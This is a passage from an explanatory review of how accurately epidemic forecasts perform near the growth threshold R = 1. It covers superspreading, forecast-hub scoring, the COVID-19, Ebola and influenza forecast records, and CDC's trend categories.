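With ten infectious people, chance outweighs the error in R. With 1,000, the error in R matters several times as much as chance, and with 100,000, chance hardly matters. The warning from Penn and colleagues is therefore most relevant to new outbreaks and small areas. A national forecast in the middle of an epidemic depends much more on the estimate of R than on chance.

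### Why epidemics stay near R = 1

Penn and colleagues note that chance would matter less if R stayed well above 1 for long, but that immunity, behaviour and control measures usually bring it back towards 1. In Krapivsky's account of control measures, governments respond to rising infections by tightening restrictions until R falls below 1. Restrictions are costly and hard to sustain once case numbers are falling, so governments relax them before the disease has disappeared. R then rises above 1 again, and the cycle repeats. Voluntary caution plays a similar role in Manrubia and Zanette's simulation.

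Krapivsky and Redner turned this cycle into a second version of their model, which they call "vacillating mitigation". After each incubation period, the rule depends on R:

- If R is above 1, multiply it by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.
- If R is below 1, multiply it by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.2.

On average, the first rule lowers R by 5% and the second raises it by 5%. The epidemic starts with one infected person and R = 2.5, and it ends when fewer than one person catches the disease in a period. It most often lasted about 400 periods and infected about 300,000 people, but the number infected typically ranged from 10,000 to 100 million. When controls only tightened, the epidemic typically lasted 18 periods and infected about 10,000 people.

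The comparison exaggerates the difference because the count for steady tightening ends at the peak of infections, when R reaches 1. If controls continued to tighten at the same pace, the decline would roughly mirror the rise, so the epidemic would last about 36 periods and infect about twice as many people as that count includes. The epidemic under alternating controls would still last about 11 times as long and infect about 15 times as many people.

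The model also keeps R near 1 by assuming that tightening and relaxation are equally strong, so it is not evidence that real governments keep R there. Krapivsky and Redner acknowledge that it has little connection to the processes that drive real epidemics. But it does show how uncertain an epidemic becomes if nobody can predict the next change in policy.

This uncertainty doesn't average out however many people are infectious, because a change in restrictions affects every case at once. The luck of individual cases does average out over thousands of cases, since each person's luck affects only their own chain of infections.

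Krapivsky's calculations show how quickly individual luck loses its importance. Suppose that control measures bring R to exactly 1 in a city of ten million people where almost everyone is still susceptible, and hold transmission at that level. The total number infected from then on, including those infectious at the start, would be:

| Infectious people when R reaches 1 | Average total | Standard deviation | Total from the SIR equations |
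|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 6,300 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 3,100 | 20,000 | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 447,000 | 21,000 | 447,000 |

When an outbreak starts with one infectious person, the SIR equations overestimate its average size by a factor of about 14. They are accurate for outbreaks that start with 10,000 infectious people, where chance changes the total by only about 5%.

The boundary between the two situations is at about N^(1/3) infectious people, or 215 in this city. Lalley (2007), in *Critical scaling of stochastic epidemic models*, explains it by counting the attempted infections that fail because the person is already immune. At R = 1, an outbreak that starts with 215 people lasts about 215 generations, with about 215 cases in each, so it leaves about 46,000 people immune, or 0.46% of the city. About one attempted infection per generation therefore fails. With far fewer starting cases, these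 failures are too rare to matter and the outbreak behaves like a branching process. If there are far more starting cases, the failures noticeably slow the epidemic, and the SIR equations describe it well.

### Superspreading

The calculations so far assume that people differ only in how long they are infectious. Some people also meet many more others, or shed more virus. The usual model gives each case its own expected number of infections, which varies around R according to a gamma distribution. The number of people a case infects then follows a negative binomial distribution with variance

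R + R²/k

where k is the dispersion parameter. A very large k means that all cases are equally infectious, and a low k means that most infect nobody while a few infect many. As *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* notes, k = 1 gives a geometric distribution, which is what exponential infectious periods produce.

With this distribution, the probability q that an outbreak from one case dies out is the smallest solution of

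q = (1 + R·(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The chance that one case starts an epidemic, 1 − q, falls steeply as k decreases:

| R | Equally infectious cases | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 60% | 14% |

An outbreak with ten cases and R = 1.2 dies out 16% of the time if k is 1 but 72% of the time if k is 0.1, where a lower k means more superspreading. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* also found that superspreading tends to make extinction more likely, using models fitted to several diseases. With R fixed at 3, models in which everyone was equally infectious always gave the lowest probability of extinction.

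Superspreading also makes rare outbreaks larger. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that, with superspreading, large outbreaks can occur even if R0 is below 1. At R = 0.9, outbreaks that start from one case average ten cases whatever k is, but the standard deviation rises from 41 to 95 cases as superspreading increases from k = 1 to k = 0.1.

Estimates of k for COVID-19 vary widely. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* compared the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries early in the pandemic. For an R0 of 2.5, it estimated a k of about 0.1 (range 0.05 to 0.2), so about 10% of cases may have caused 80% of infections. A systematic review, *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic*, found 28 studies with average estimates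 from 0.04 to 2.97, of which 93% were below 1.

Superspreading adds noise even when case numbers are fairly high. If 1,000 cases have an R of 1, the next generation has 1,000 cases on average. The standard deviation is 32 if all cases are equally infectious and 105 if k is 0.1. With a k of 0.1, chance alone can easily produce 1,100 new cases, which would look like an R of 1.1.

### Is a forecast always most sensitive at the threshold?

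The chance of an epidemic is zero up to R0 = 1 and positive above it. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, found that small errors matter most at this threshold only if superspreading is not too strong.

They started from the negative binomial distribution, which gives the probability that a case infects 0, 1, 2 or more people, up to 1,000. They multiplied each probability by its own random factor very close to 1, rescaled the results so that they added up to 1, and calculated the new extinction probability. If u is the original extinction probability, u′ is the new one and δ is the size of the disturbance, the sensitivity in one trial is

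|u − u′| / (δ·u)

Boudreau and colleagues combined 1,000 such trials for each pair of R0 and k values, with R0 from 0.8 to 4 and k from 0.01 to 10. Sensitivity was highest near R0 = 1 when k was above about 0.3, and at a larger R0 when k was lower. At k = 0.12, for example, sensitivity rose 28%, from 0.167 at R0 = 1.4 to 0.214 at R0 = 3.8.

They attribute the difference to how the chance of an epidemic changes with R0. If cases are about equally infectious, that chance rises steeply just above the threshold. With strong superspreading it rises slowly, so an error changes it less. They say it is still unclear what mechanism puts the boundary at 0.3.

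They also calculated the sensitivity for real outbreaks:

| Outbreak | R0 | k | Chance of an epidemic from one case | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, Italy, 2009 | 1.32 | 8.09 | 37–42% | 0.52–0.54 |
| Mpox, UK, 2022–2023 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 13–35% | 0.25–0.39 |
| SARS-CoV-2, China, 2020 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 6–21% | 0.08–0.28 |

A sensitivity of 0.5 means that a 10% disturbance can change the extinction probability by up to about five percentage points. The forecast for influenza, the disease closest to the threshold, is therefore the most sensitive of the three. Superspreading moves the peak in sensitivity away from the threshold but also makes it much lower.

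With an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.1, one imported case has only a 14% chance of starting an epidemic, but 30 imported cases have a 99% chance. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that a small outbreak is certain for most values of R0 if k is below 0.3, but this is misleading for a disease that arrives repeatedly.

#### Contact networks

Boudreau and colleagues repeated the test on networks in which an infected person passes the disease to each contact with a fixed probability, this time perturbing the distribution of the number of contacts. In this model, the chance that one case starts an epidemic equals the share of the population that a large epidemic infects, so the results also apply to the epidemic's final size.

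In random networks where people have similar numbers of contacts, sensitivity was highest at the threshold. In networks where the share of people with j contacts is proportional to j^(−α), so that a few people have very many contacts, the pattern depended on α. For α above about 3, sensitivity kept rising as transmission increased. For α between 2.2 and 3, sensitivity had one peak at the threshold and a larger one above it. For α below 2.2, where contacts are most uneven, the only peak was at the threshold, which in such networks is at a transmission probability of zero.

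The parallel with superspreading is incomplete because the most uneven networks behave like the even ones. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that in networks with moderately large hubs, outbreaks become trapped around the hubs, so whether an epidemic spreads further depends on the connections between hubs.

#### Does the peak depend on how sensitivity is measured?

The published values do not quite match the published formula. For influenza, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 0.88, but the highest value the paper reports for any combination of R0 and k is 0.78. Without the division by u, the formula gives 0.53, which is within the published range. The published values therefore seem to be absolute changes in the extinction probability. An appendix to the preprint, *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (2025), distinguishes this absolute measure from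 the relative one.

Where the change peaks depends on whether it is divided by the extinction probability. At k = 10, where superspreading is weak, the plain change is largest at the threshold, at about 0.8, and falls to 0.04 at R0 = 4. After dividing, the change is still about 0.8 at the threshold but 1.0 at R0 = 4, because extinction is so unlikely there that even a tiny change is relatively large. On this scale, the peak is not at the threshold even with weak superspreading.

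Someone preparing for an epidemic would probably care more about the relative change in the chance of an epidemic, which is the absolute change divided by that chance, 1 − u. As R0 falls towards 1, this chance approaches zero but the absolute change does not, so the relative sensitivity grows without limit for every value of k.

Shu and colleagues had a similar problem when they used the variation in outbreak sizes to locate the threshold. The standard deviation divided by the average peaked at the threshold, but the variance divided by the average peaked clearly above it, because large epidemics dominate the variance.

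The effect of an error also depends on which input is wrong. Boudreau and colleagues perturb the whole distribution of secondary cases, whereas forecasters often worry about R0 alone. Even with strong superspreading, an error in R0 changes the chance of an epidemic more near the threshold, in both absolute and relative terms. At k = 0.1, raising R0 from 1.0 to 1.1 raises the chance from zero to 1.7%, while raising it from 2.5 to 2.6 raises the chance only from 13.9% to 14.4%.

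The disturbances in the test are also more uniform than real errors, since every probability is equally likely to be off by, say, 1%. If 70% of cases infect nobody, a forecaster who traces the contacts of 100 cases can estimate that share with a standard error of about 7% of its value. But if 1% of cases infect 20 or more people, that share's standard error is about as large as the share itself, and the sample may not include any such cases. Boudreau and colleagues note that their method could use more realistic errors, which would show whether the boundary at k = 0.3 holds for the data forecasters have.

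## How have real forecasts fared when epidemics changed direction?

Real-time forecasts have often missed the start and end of epidemic waves. Combined forecasts from many teams have usually been more accurate than assuming nothing will change, especially one or two weeks ahead. Small data errors near the epidemic threshold explain some of the missed turning points, but in the largest failures transmission changed too much for a small error to be the cause.

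### How researchers score forecasts

Most of the evidence comes from forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many teams every week before anyone knows the outcome. A hub usually also publishes an ensemble that combines these predictions, often by taking their median.

Teams submit ranges as well as single numbers. If a team's 95% intervals are reliable, they contain the outcome 95% of the time, a share known as coverage. A team could achieve high coverage with uselessly wide intervals, so hubs also use the weighted interval score, which penalizes both width and misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

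(α/2)·(u − l) + distance from the outcome to the interval

A forecast interval receives a larger penalty the farther the outcome falls outside it. For example, a 95% interval of 800 to 1,200 cases receives 10 penalty points if the outcome falls inside it and 310 if there are 1,500 cases. The full score averages these penalties over several intervals and includes the error of the median forecast.

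Hubs divide each forecast's score by that of a "no change" baseline, which predicts that the latest weekly count will continue, with a range based on past changes. A ratio below 1 means the forecast beat the baseline.

The baseline is hard to beat near the threshold, where case numbers change slowly, and easier to beat during steady growth. A good ratio therefore doesn't show that a forecaster predicted a turning point.

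### COVID-19 cases in the United States

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evaluation by epidemic phase in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They scored 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole.

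Most models were overconfident. Only one, LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that contained the outcome at least 90% of the time for counties, states and the nation alike. The worst model's intervals contained it 23% of the time. LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021, so it made no forecasts for the Delta and Omicron waves. The hub's ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state, but it failed when the epidemic changed direction, which is when people most needed it. As the winter wave began in November 2020, its 95% intervals for states and territories contained the outcome less than half the time, even one week ahead. In January 2021 it missed a large national decline.

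In December 2021, as Omicron spread, case numbers in most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% prediction intervals at every forecast horizon. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts that month.

Lopez and colleagues used estimates of Rt to sort the forecast weeks into four phases:

| Phase | How most models scored | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Worst | Too few cases |
| Peak | Better than in rising or falling phases | Too few cases, though several teams predicted too many |
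| Falling | Second worst | Too many cases |
| Low point | Well, with the highest coverage | Often predicted a decline |

Forecasts scored worst while cases were rising or falling quickly, when R is usually well away from 1. Compound growth would suggest this, because a forecast of no change is nearly right around a peak and badly wrong during a surge. Some phases are also harder to forecast than others. Lopez and colleagues compared forecasts in every phase with the baseline's average over all phases, and the baseline itself did relatively well at peaks.

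They also checked the direction of each forecast and found that predictions of an increase were most common for peak weeks. This doesn't show how often forecasters got the direction wrong, because direction was measured from the latest count available when the team made its forecast. A forecast made three weeks before a peak should predict an increase, since cases will be higher at the peak. Most teams predicted too few cases for peak weeks.

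### COVID-19 in Europe

The European hub had a similar record. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, evaluated 29 models for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The median score of the individual models was 1.04 times the baseline's, or slightly worse than assuming no change. The ensemble did much better:

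| Ensemble forecast | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, score relative to baseline | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths, score relative to baseline | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The ensemble's 95% intervals for cases contained the outcome about 95% of the time one week ahead but were too narrow at longer horizons. Its intervals for deaths were reliable at all four horizons.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, and often already counted as cases. COVID-19 usually passes from one person to the next in less than a week, so cases three or four weeks ahead depend on infections that have not yet happened. Sherratt and colleagues point out that case forecasts beyond two weeks hold only if transmission and detection stay stable.

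They judged from plots that the forecasts were good in stable periods and poor at longer horizons when the trend changed. They did not score turning points separately.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluated forecasts from 13 teams as the second wave started in autumn 2020. Its evidence is less open to selective reporting because the researchers registered their evaluation plan before the forecasts began. The teams' prediction intervals were generally too narrow. Several models beat the baseline for deaths up to four weeks ahead, but they beat it for cases only at shorter horizons.

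Results from a Slovenian national model seem to contradict the American ones. *Extended compartmental model for modeling COVID-19 epidemic in Slovenia* reports that the model's 2021 forecasts were less accurate at the start and near the peak of a wave than during steady growth or decline. The results may differ because the researchers defined the phases of a wave differently. Lopez and colleagues could count the first weeks of a surge as part of the rising phase, while the Slovenian researchers treated them as the start of a wave. A model that extends the current trend will do badly in those weeks and better once growth is steady.

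### The Ebola projections of 2014

In September 2014, CDC projected that if Ebola kept spreading without further intervention, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. By that date, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases to the World Health Organization (WHO). *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites the 550,000 projection as one of several that greatly exceeded the outcome.

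The projection was therefore about 29 times too high. Its data ended in late August, and overestimating the average growth rate by 0.024 per day over the following 140 days or so would produce an error that large. Because Ebola takes about 15 days to pass from one person to the next, this corresponds to an error of about 0.35 in R, which is much more than a small data error near the threshold.

But CDC's figure of 550,000 was a scenario, and its main condition did not hold because governments and aid agencies greatly expanded treatment, isolation and safe burial. It was therefore not a failed forecast, although many people read it as one. In the same CDC model, the epidemic almost ended by January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited transmission.

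Other projections were too high even when they allowed for intervention. One study projected 170,000 cases in the worst case for Montserrado county, which contains Liberia's capital, and 40,000 in the best case, with much stronger control measures. A CDC update, *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014), gives 6,878 reported cases for all of Liberia by 11 November, when weekly cases were already past their peak. Underreporting probably doesn't explain the gap. According to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, WHO estimated in August that the true number of cases was two to four times the reported number, and four times 6,878 is about 27,500, still below the best-case projection. Another model, in which the reproduction number declined over time, still projected that the epidemic could exceed 140,000 cases.

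Researchers were also slow to see the turning point. Liberia's weekly cases peaked between 14 and 20 September, just before CDC published its projection. Yet *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, which uses case counts up to 25 October, still describes "intense growth" in Liberia. Shaman, Yang and Kandula (2014) made six-week forecasts in real time, but their paper of 31 October, *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak*, reported continued growth in the region and only "some evidence of slowing growth" in Liberia. Publication delays explain some of this lag, and late case reports probably added to it.

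The epidemic ended while the vast majority of people were still susceptible, so a simple SIR model with constant rates could not have predicted the decline. Control measures, more cautious behaviour and uneven exposure to the virus could all have contributed.

### Influenza forecasts since 2022

CDC's influenza hub, FluSight, has the longest recent record. Its forecasts cover hospital admissions in the current week and the next three. In Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, the ensemble that CDC used at the time beat the baseline in all three seasons. The national results were:

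| Season | Models | Score relative to baseline | Average error, ensemble | Average error, baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 26 | 0.70 | 3,931 admissions | 4,649 admissions | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 30 | 0.74 | 2,890 admissions | 3,369 admissions | 91% |
| 2024–25 | 37 | 0.56 | 4,103 admissions | 6,698 admissions | 92% |

The ensemble had its biggest advantage in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes. This is good evidence that combined forecasts can be useful in such a season, but weaker evidence that they anticipate turning points, because a baseline that assumes no change will do badly when admissions change quickly.

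The ensemble was less reliable at the turning points. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* found that coverage was lowest on 30 December 2023, when admissions peaked. The ensemble's 50% intervals also missed the rise in November and the decline in January. Those two misses alone would be weak evidence of unreliability, since a 50% interval should miss half the time.

An ensemble might react faster if it gave more weight to the teams that had recently done best. Frutos and colleagues tested this retrospectively on archived forecasts. In 2024–25, an average weighted by the previous two weeks' performance improved the national score by 20% and came closer to the observed admissions while they were rising. In 2022–23, the same method scored 62% worse than the baseline. A method that adapts quickly can put too much weight on a team that was briefly lucky.

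RespiCast, Europe's respiratory forecasting hub, covers 26 countries. Its ensemble beat a no-change baseline in 2023–24 and 2024–25, but its prediction intervals were somewhat too narrow, according to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026).

### The 2025–26 season

The following winter, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) reported that forecast accuracy had again declined during rapid changes. The agency's ensemble predicted between 4,100 and 24,000 admissions for the last week of February, a range that covers very different demands on hospitals. In November 2026, with 36 groups contributing, CDC still warned that the ensemble might not reliably predict rapid changes.

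CDC's seasonal outlook for 2025–26 predicted the combined peak in respiratory hospitalizations more accurately than the COVID-19 peak. In August 2025, CDC expected the combined peak of COVID-19, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus, to be within 20% of the previous winter's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* puts the peak at 16.6 hospitalizations per 100,000 people, 15% below the previous 19.5. But CDC had expected the COVID-19 peak to be similar or higher, and it fell by more than half, from 4.2 to 2.0. The median predicted date for the peak was 10 January, close to the actual peak in the first days of the month.

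The CDC lists several possible reasons for the small COVID-19 peak: immunity from a large summer wave, the lack of a new variant that evades immunity, milder disease, and less testing or reporting. It had modelled the season both with and without such a variant, so the lack of one is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hospital admissions alone are not enough to distinguish among the other reasons.

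Forecasters on the platform Metaculus also did well on the combined peak. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update* (2025) predicted a peak of 17.4 hospitalizations per 100,000, with a range of 14.7 to 20.9, most likely around 12 January. The forecasters were much less certain about measles, where a slight difference in immunity can decide whether an outbreak grows. Their 50% interval for American cases in 2026 ran from 306 to 1,572.

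*Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) evaluates forecasts made 28 days ahead in 2025. The COVID-19 forecasts were slow to pick up the rise at the start of the season. Near the peaks of influenza and RSV, real-time estimates suggested that hospitalizations were still increasing, but estimates made at the end of the season, with later data, did not. The ranges of the two sets of estimates overlapped, so the real-time range included some of the values that were plausible given the later data.

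### Machine-learning forecasters

AI systems have recently produced some of the best season-wide scores, but a widely noticed early result was misleading. Google's ERA system uses a language model to write and gradually improve forecasting programs. In a test on past data, ERA appeared to beat CDC's ensemble by 11% for COVID-19 hospitalizations in 2024–25. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that virtually all of this advantage came from using corrected data that nobody had at the time.

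ERA and the ensemble scored the same when the latest data point was later revised by at most 1%, but ERA scored 31% better when the revision exceeded 25%. In the nine cases with the largest revisions, the ensemble's average penalty was more than twice as high, because it had relied on counts that turned out to be wrong.

A revised version then competed in real time during the 2025–26 season. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that its combined forecasts matched or beat CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. According to Bracher and Funk, it led the rankings for all three diseases. These results are averaged over the season, so they don't show how well the system handled turning points. The most useful comparison would cover only the weeks just before admissions started to rise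 or fall.

Another model, Influpaint, generates possible influenza seasons much as image generators fill in missing parts of a picture. In real-time forecasts for 2023–24, it ranked 24th of 27 models, and its 90% intervals contained the outcome only 72% of the time. After its developers improved it, it was among the top models in 2024–25, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that over ten FluSight seasons up to 2024–25, no type of model was consistently best, but CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year.

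### Does the threshold explain the errors?

Being near the threshold explains why a forecast gets the direction wrong better than it explains a large numerical error. If a forecaster estimates R at 1.05 when it stays at 0.95, the forecast shows cases rising when they are falling. But with a generation time of five days, the forecast for four weeks ahead is only 1.75 times the true value.

Now suppose the forecaster correctly estimates R at 1.25, but R drops to 0.75 the next day. The forecaster predicts that cases will double every two weeks, but they halve instead, so the four-week forecast is 16 times too high. Perfect data on the day of the forecast would not have helped, because R changed afterwards.

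The Omicron surge resembles the second example, since a new variant changed transmission within weeks. Ebola in Liberia does too, though the change had probably begun before CDC published its projection. New Zealand's influenza and RSV peaks are closer to the first example, because hospitalizations were changing slowly and later data were enough to change the estimated direction.

Hub evaluations are a poor test of the threshold explanation because they mostly score how close the predicted numbers were, not whether the forecast got the direction right. An evaluation of direction would need to compare each forecast with the trend in the week it covers, and report how often forecasters predicted growth when the epidemic was shrinking, or the reverse, while R was within, say, 0.1 of 1.

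### How to separate the causes

Hubs keep dated copies of their forecasts, so researchers can investigate why a particular one failed.

Researchers could measure the effect of late data by running the same model on the counts available at the time and again on the final counts. Lopez and colleagues did a simpler check by leaving out weeks whose case counts later changed, and their results were essentially the same. Revisions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the American failures. Bracher and Funk's comparison suggests that revisions can matter a great deal in particular weeks, such as those around holidays, even if their average effect is modest. In their forecasting team's notes, *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) describe incomplete early data as one of the main difficulties.

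Researchers could test whether the threshold was responsible for a forecast's failure by changing the original data slightly, within its known error. If the predicted direction flips and R actually stayed close to 1, a small error was enough to reverse the forecast. The Spanish lockdown forecast shows why it matters whether R stayed close to 1, because reporting delays can also make a model uncertain about a change in transmission that has already happened.

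To test whether a forecast missed a turning point because of a new variant, policy or change in behaviour, researchers could give the model information from after the forecast, such as the variant's actual spread, the dates of restrictions or the change in people's contacts. If the model then predicts the turning point, the missing information probably caused the error. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. In a simulated test in *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025), none of the models predicted an abrupt rise in transmission when the earlier data showed no sign of it.

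Variants, policies and behaviour often change together, so a single national epidemic may not show which of them made a forecast fail. Comparing regions where these changes came at different times can help. If forecasts fail in each region just as a variant arrives, whatever the local rules, the variant is the likelier cause. Policy is a better explanation if they fail on the day restrictions change, in regions with and without the variant. Surveys of how many contacts people have each day could help isolate voluntary caution by showing whether behaviour changed before the rules did.

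## What can a forecaster usefully say near the threshold?

Near the threshold, a forecaster can usefully give the probability that infections are growing and describe what would happen if they are and if they aren't. A single predicted number of cases is much less useful.

Suppose a region has 1,000 daily cases, and a forecaster estimates R at 1.00 with a standard error of 0.05. If R stays constant, daily cases after n generations will be 1,000·Rⁿ:

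| Generations ahead | Median forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 660 to 1,450 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 360 to 2,550 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 130 to 6,500 |

The median of 1,000 cases suggests a stable epidemic, but there is only a 16% chance that the number of cases after 20 generations will be between 800 and 1,200. There is about a one in four chance that cases will at least double, and about the same chance that they will at least halve. The mean, about 1,580, is no better a guide. With a standard error of only 0.01, the median would be the same, but the range would be 670 to 1,470.

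If the uncertainty in R follows a normal distribution, the probability that R exceeds 1 is

P(R > 1) = Φ((estimated R − 1) / standard error)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An estimate of 1.00 gives 50%, and an estimate of 1.05 with a standard error of 0.05 gives 84%. So does an estimate of 1.01 with a standard error of 0.01, although that epidemic would grow much more slowly. The probability therefore needs a description of each future beside it:

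| After 20 generations | If R is above 1 | If R is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Median daily cases | 1,900 | 500 |
| 90% range | 1,060 to 6,500 | 130 to 940 |

A hospital manager can plan for the outcome in either column. In this example, outcomes between the two are also possible, because R could be anywhere around 1. The two outcomes are far apart when control measures can fail. In the city that can isolate only 100 people a day, an outbreak causes about 2,000 infections at an R0 of 1.9 and more than eight million at 2.1.

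### How CDC reports the trend

CDC publishes weekly trends for COVID-19, influenza and RSV. It sorts each area into a category by the probability that Rt is above 1, with the cut-offs given in CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, which the agency updated in November 2026. The last two columns show which estimates of Rt would fall into each category at two levels of precision:

| Category | Probability that Rt > 1 | Rt, standard error 0.05 | Rt, standard error 0.01 |
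|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | Above 90% | Above 1.064 | Above 1.013 |
| Likely growing | 75% to 90% | 1.034 to 1.064 | 1.007 to 1.013 |
| Not changing | 25% to 75% | 0.966 to 1.034 | 0.993 to 1.007 |
| Likely declining | 10% to 25% | 0.936 to 0.966 | 0.987 to 0.993 |
| Declining | Below 10% | Below 0.936 | Below 0.987 |

"Direction unclear" would be a more accurate name for the middle category than "not changing", because the category includes epidemics whose direction is unknown as well as those that are flat. The region with 1,000 daily cases would be labelled "not changing", even though its cases could plausibly fall by 87% or rise more than sixfold over the next 20 generations.

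The categories also don't show how many people are ill, as CDC warns. Becker's Hospital Review's *COVID cases rising in most states* reports a national Rt of 1.09 and a 99.85% probability of growth. At the time, COVID-19 accounted for only 0.87% of emergency department visits, which CDC classes as a low burden.

CDC estimates Rt from emergency department visits, assuming that a steady share of infected people go to hospital. For COVID-19, the delays given in CDC's *Behind the Model* add up to about eight days between infection and the visit, so most visits caused by today's infections have yet to happen. The model predicts visits for the next two weeks and shifts them back in time to estimate current infections. The category is therefore partly a forecast, even though it describes the present.

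In June 2026 CDC switched to a new model that also covers local areas. It assumes that trends change smoothly, and it estimates each area using data from the rest of the state and from places linked to it by commuting, as well as the area's own data. This makes the estimates more stable where few people are ill. But they will probably respond more slowly to sharp turns, and a small area where infections are growing may appear to be declining like its neighbours.

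#### How accurate the categories were

The main published assessment covers the COVID-19 wave of summer 2024. *Detection of Real-Time Changes in Direction of COVID-19 Transmission* (Richard, Susswein and colleagues, 2024) compared the categories with emergency visits on four dates. On 10 May, the national category was already "growing", when COVID-19 caused only 0.3% of visits. In New Mexico, hospitals had reported 99 visits for the latest week, an apparent decline from 130 the week before. The model allowed for late reports and classified the state as "growing". The final count for the latest week was 141.

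The categories were slower at the peak. New Mexico was first classified as "declining" on 6 September, after reported visits had dropped from 489 to 304 in a week. Richard and colleagues describe this as confirmation that the drop was real, not as early warning. National visits had peaked in late August, but 25 of the 48 jurisdictions with an estimate were still classified as "not changing" on 6 September.

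A category can also go out of date quickly. CDC classified eight states as "declining" or "likely declining" on 10 May, and by 5 July it classified all eight as "growing" or "likely growing". The May labels may have been right at the time, but anyone who used them to plan for July would have expected the wrong trend.

This evidence is encouraging but thin, because CDC staff and state officials assessed CDC's own system, on one wave, when it used a model the agency has since replaced. According to CDC, the new model predicted visits one week ahead at least as well as the old one in 2024–25. The most useful test would be to count how often infections grew in areas labelled "likely growing". If the probabilities are reliable, that should be between 75% and 90% of the time.

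### Measuring the distance to the threshold

The methods described so far estimate R from the trend in cases. Another method uses the fluctuations in cases instead, and it can work even while a disease is below the threshold and causing only small outbreaks.

Suppose travellers keep bringing in a disease with an R below 1. Each imported case starts a chain of infections that eventually dies out. As R approaches 1, the chains get longer, so a week with unusually many cases affects the count for many weeks afterwards. Physicists call this critical slowing down. It raises the variance of the counts and their autocorrelation (the correlation between one count and the next).

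Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, give the formulas for a large susceptible population. With ζ imported cases a week and a recovery rate of γ per week, the number of infectious people has

mean = ζ / (γ·(1 − R))

variance = ζ / (γ·(1 − R)²)

correlation between counts δ weeks apart = exp(−γ·(1 − R)·δ)

With one imported case a week and infections that last a week on average, this gives:

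| R | Mean number infectious | Variance | Correlation from week to week | Time for a disturbance to fade to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.61 | 2 weeks |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 10 weeks |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 | 0.95 | 20 weeks |

O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, estimate that distance from the speed at which disturbances fade. They calculate the autocorrelation of a series of counts at many time lags, then fit a curve that decays exponentially, with or without regular oscillations. They calculate the distance from the fitted decay rate and frequency. Oscillations usually mean that the disease is already above the threshold and returns in cycles.

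The method was tested on simulated epidemics in a city of ten million people, using 20 years of weekly data (1,040 observations). Counts of infected people gave usable estimates on both sides of the threshold. Counts of susceptible people did not work below it, because births and deaths replace the population over decades, and this slow turnover hides the effect of transmission. When the simulated health service missed more infections, more of the data sets contained too little information to give any estimate, but the estimates that could be made were not clearly less accurate.

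#### How much data it takes

Twenty years of data is a lot, but the record has to be much longer than the time a disturbance takes to fade, and near the threshold that time is long. If counts are perfect and R stays constant over T weeks, the standard error of a distance 1 − R estimated from autocorrelation is roughly

√( 2·(1 − R) / (γ·T) )

Suppose infections last one week and R is 0.95, which is 0.05 below the threshold. After two years of data, the standard error of the estimated distance is 0.03, which is too large to rule out that the disease is at the threshold. After 20 years, the standard error is 0.01. The method therefore suits gradual changes, such as a slow decline in vaccination, but is of little use to a forecaster who needs to know whether influenza is growing this month.

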